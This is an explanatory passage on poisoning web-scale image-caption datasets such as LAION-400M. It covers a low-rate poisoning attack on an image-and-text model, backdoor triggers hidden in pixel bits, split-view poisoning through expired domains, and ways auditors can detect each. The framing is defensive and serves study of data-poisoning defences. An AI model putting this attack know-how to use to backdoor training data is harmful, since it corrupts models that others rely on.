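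Poisoning rates can also be extremely low. Carlini and colleagues trained an image-and-text model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. They chose images whose captions already mentioned the target class and left those captions unchanged. The model misclassified a chosen picture as that class in 60% of the tests. This attack had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor, but it shows how few poisoned images an attack can need.

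A detector that flags 2% of clean images would flag about 8 million in a dataset of this size. Even if it caught all 1,000 poisoned ones, only one flagged image in 8,000 would be poisoned. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 400,000.

Bit comparisons can work at rates that low, and they don't need classes. The auditor can take the lowest bits of the first 64 colour values in each file, sort the results and look for repeats, which avoids the impractical task of comparing all pairs of 400 million images. If those bits were random, the whole dataset would probably contain no accidental match. A payload that starts at the first pixel, like "Apple", would produce repeats. As in the other bit comparisons, the auditor would first have to skip values of 0 and 255 and remove duplicate photographs, and the method doesn't work on JPEG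 files.

For other triggers, the auditor needs a substitute for classes. One option is to group images by their captions, since a backdoor has to connect the trigger with some idea, and the poisoned captions will probably share that idea. An attacker could phrase the idea in many ways, so grouping captions by meaning should work better than matching exact words.

An auditor can also compare each picture with its caption, using a model trained on other data. This could catch a truck captioned "a small bird", but not a correctly captioned bird with a hidden trigger.

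The NSA recommends trusting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule also discards every photograph published only once.

Grouping by website looks more promising against split-view poisoning. Someone who buys an expired domain controls all the images on it, so the poisoned images should be concentrated on a few domains that recently changed owners. An auditor can check ownership records, compare the hashes and examine the few suspicious domains closely, which is far less work than examining 400 million images.
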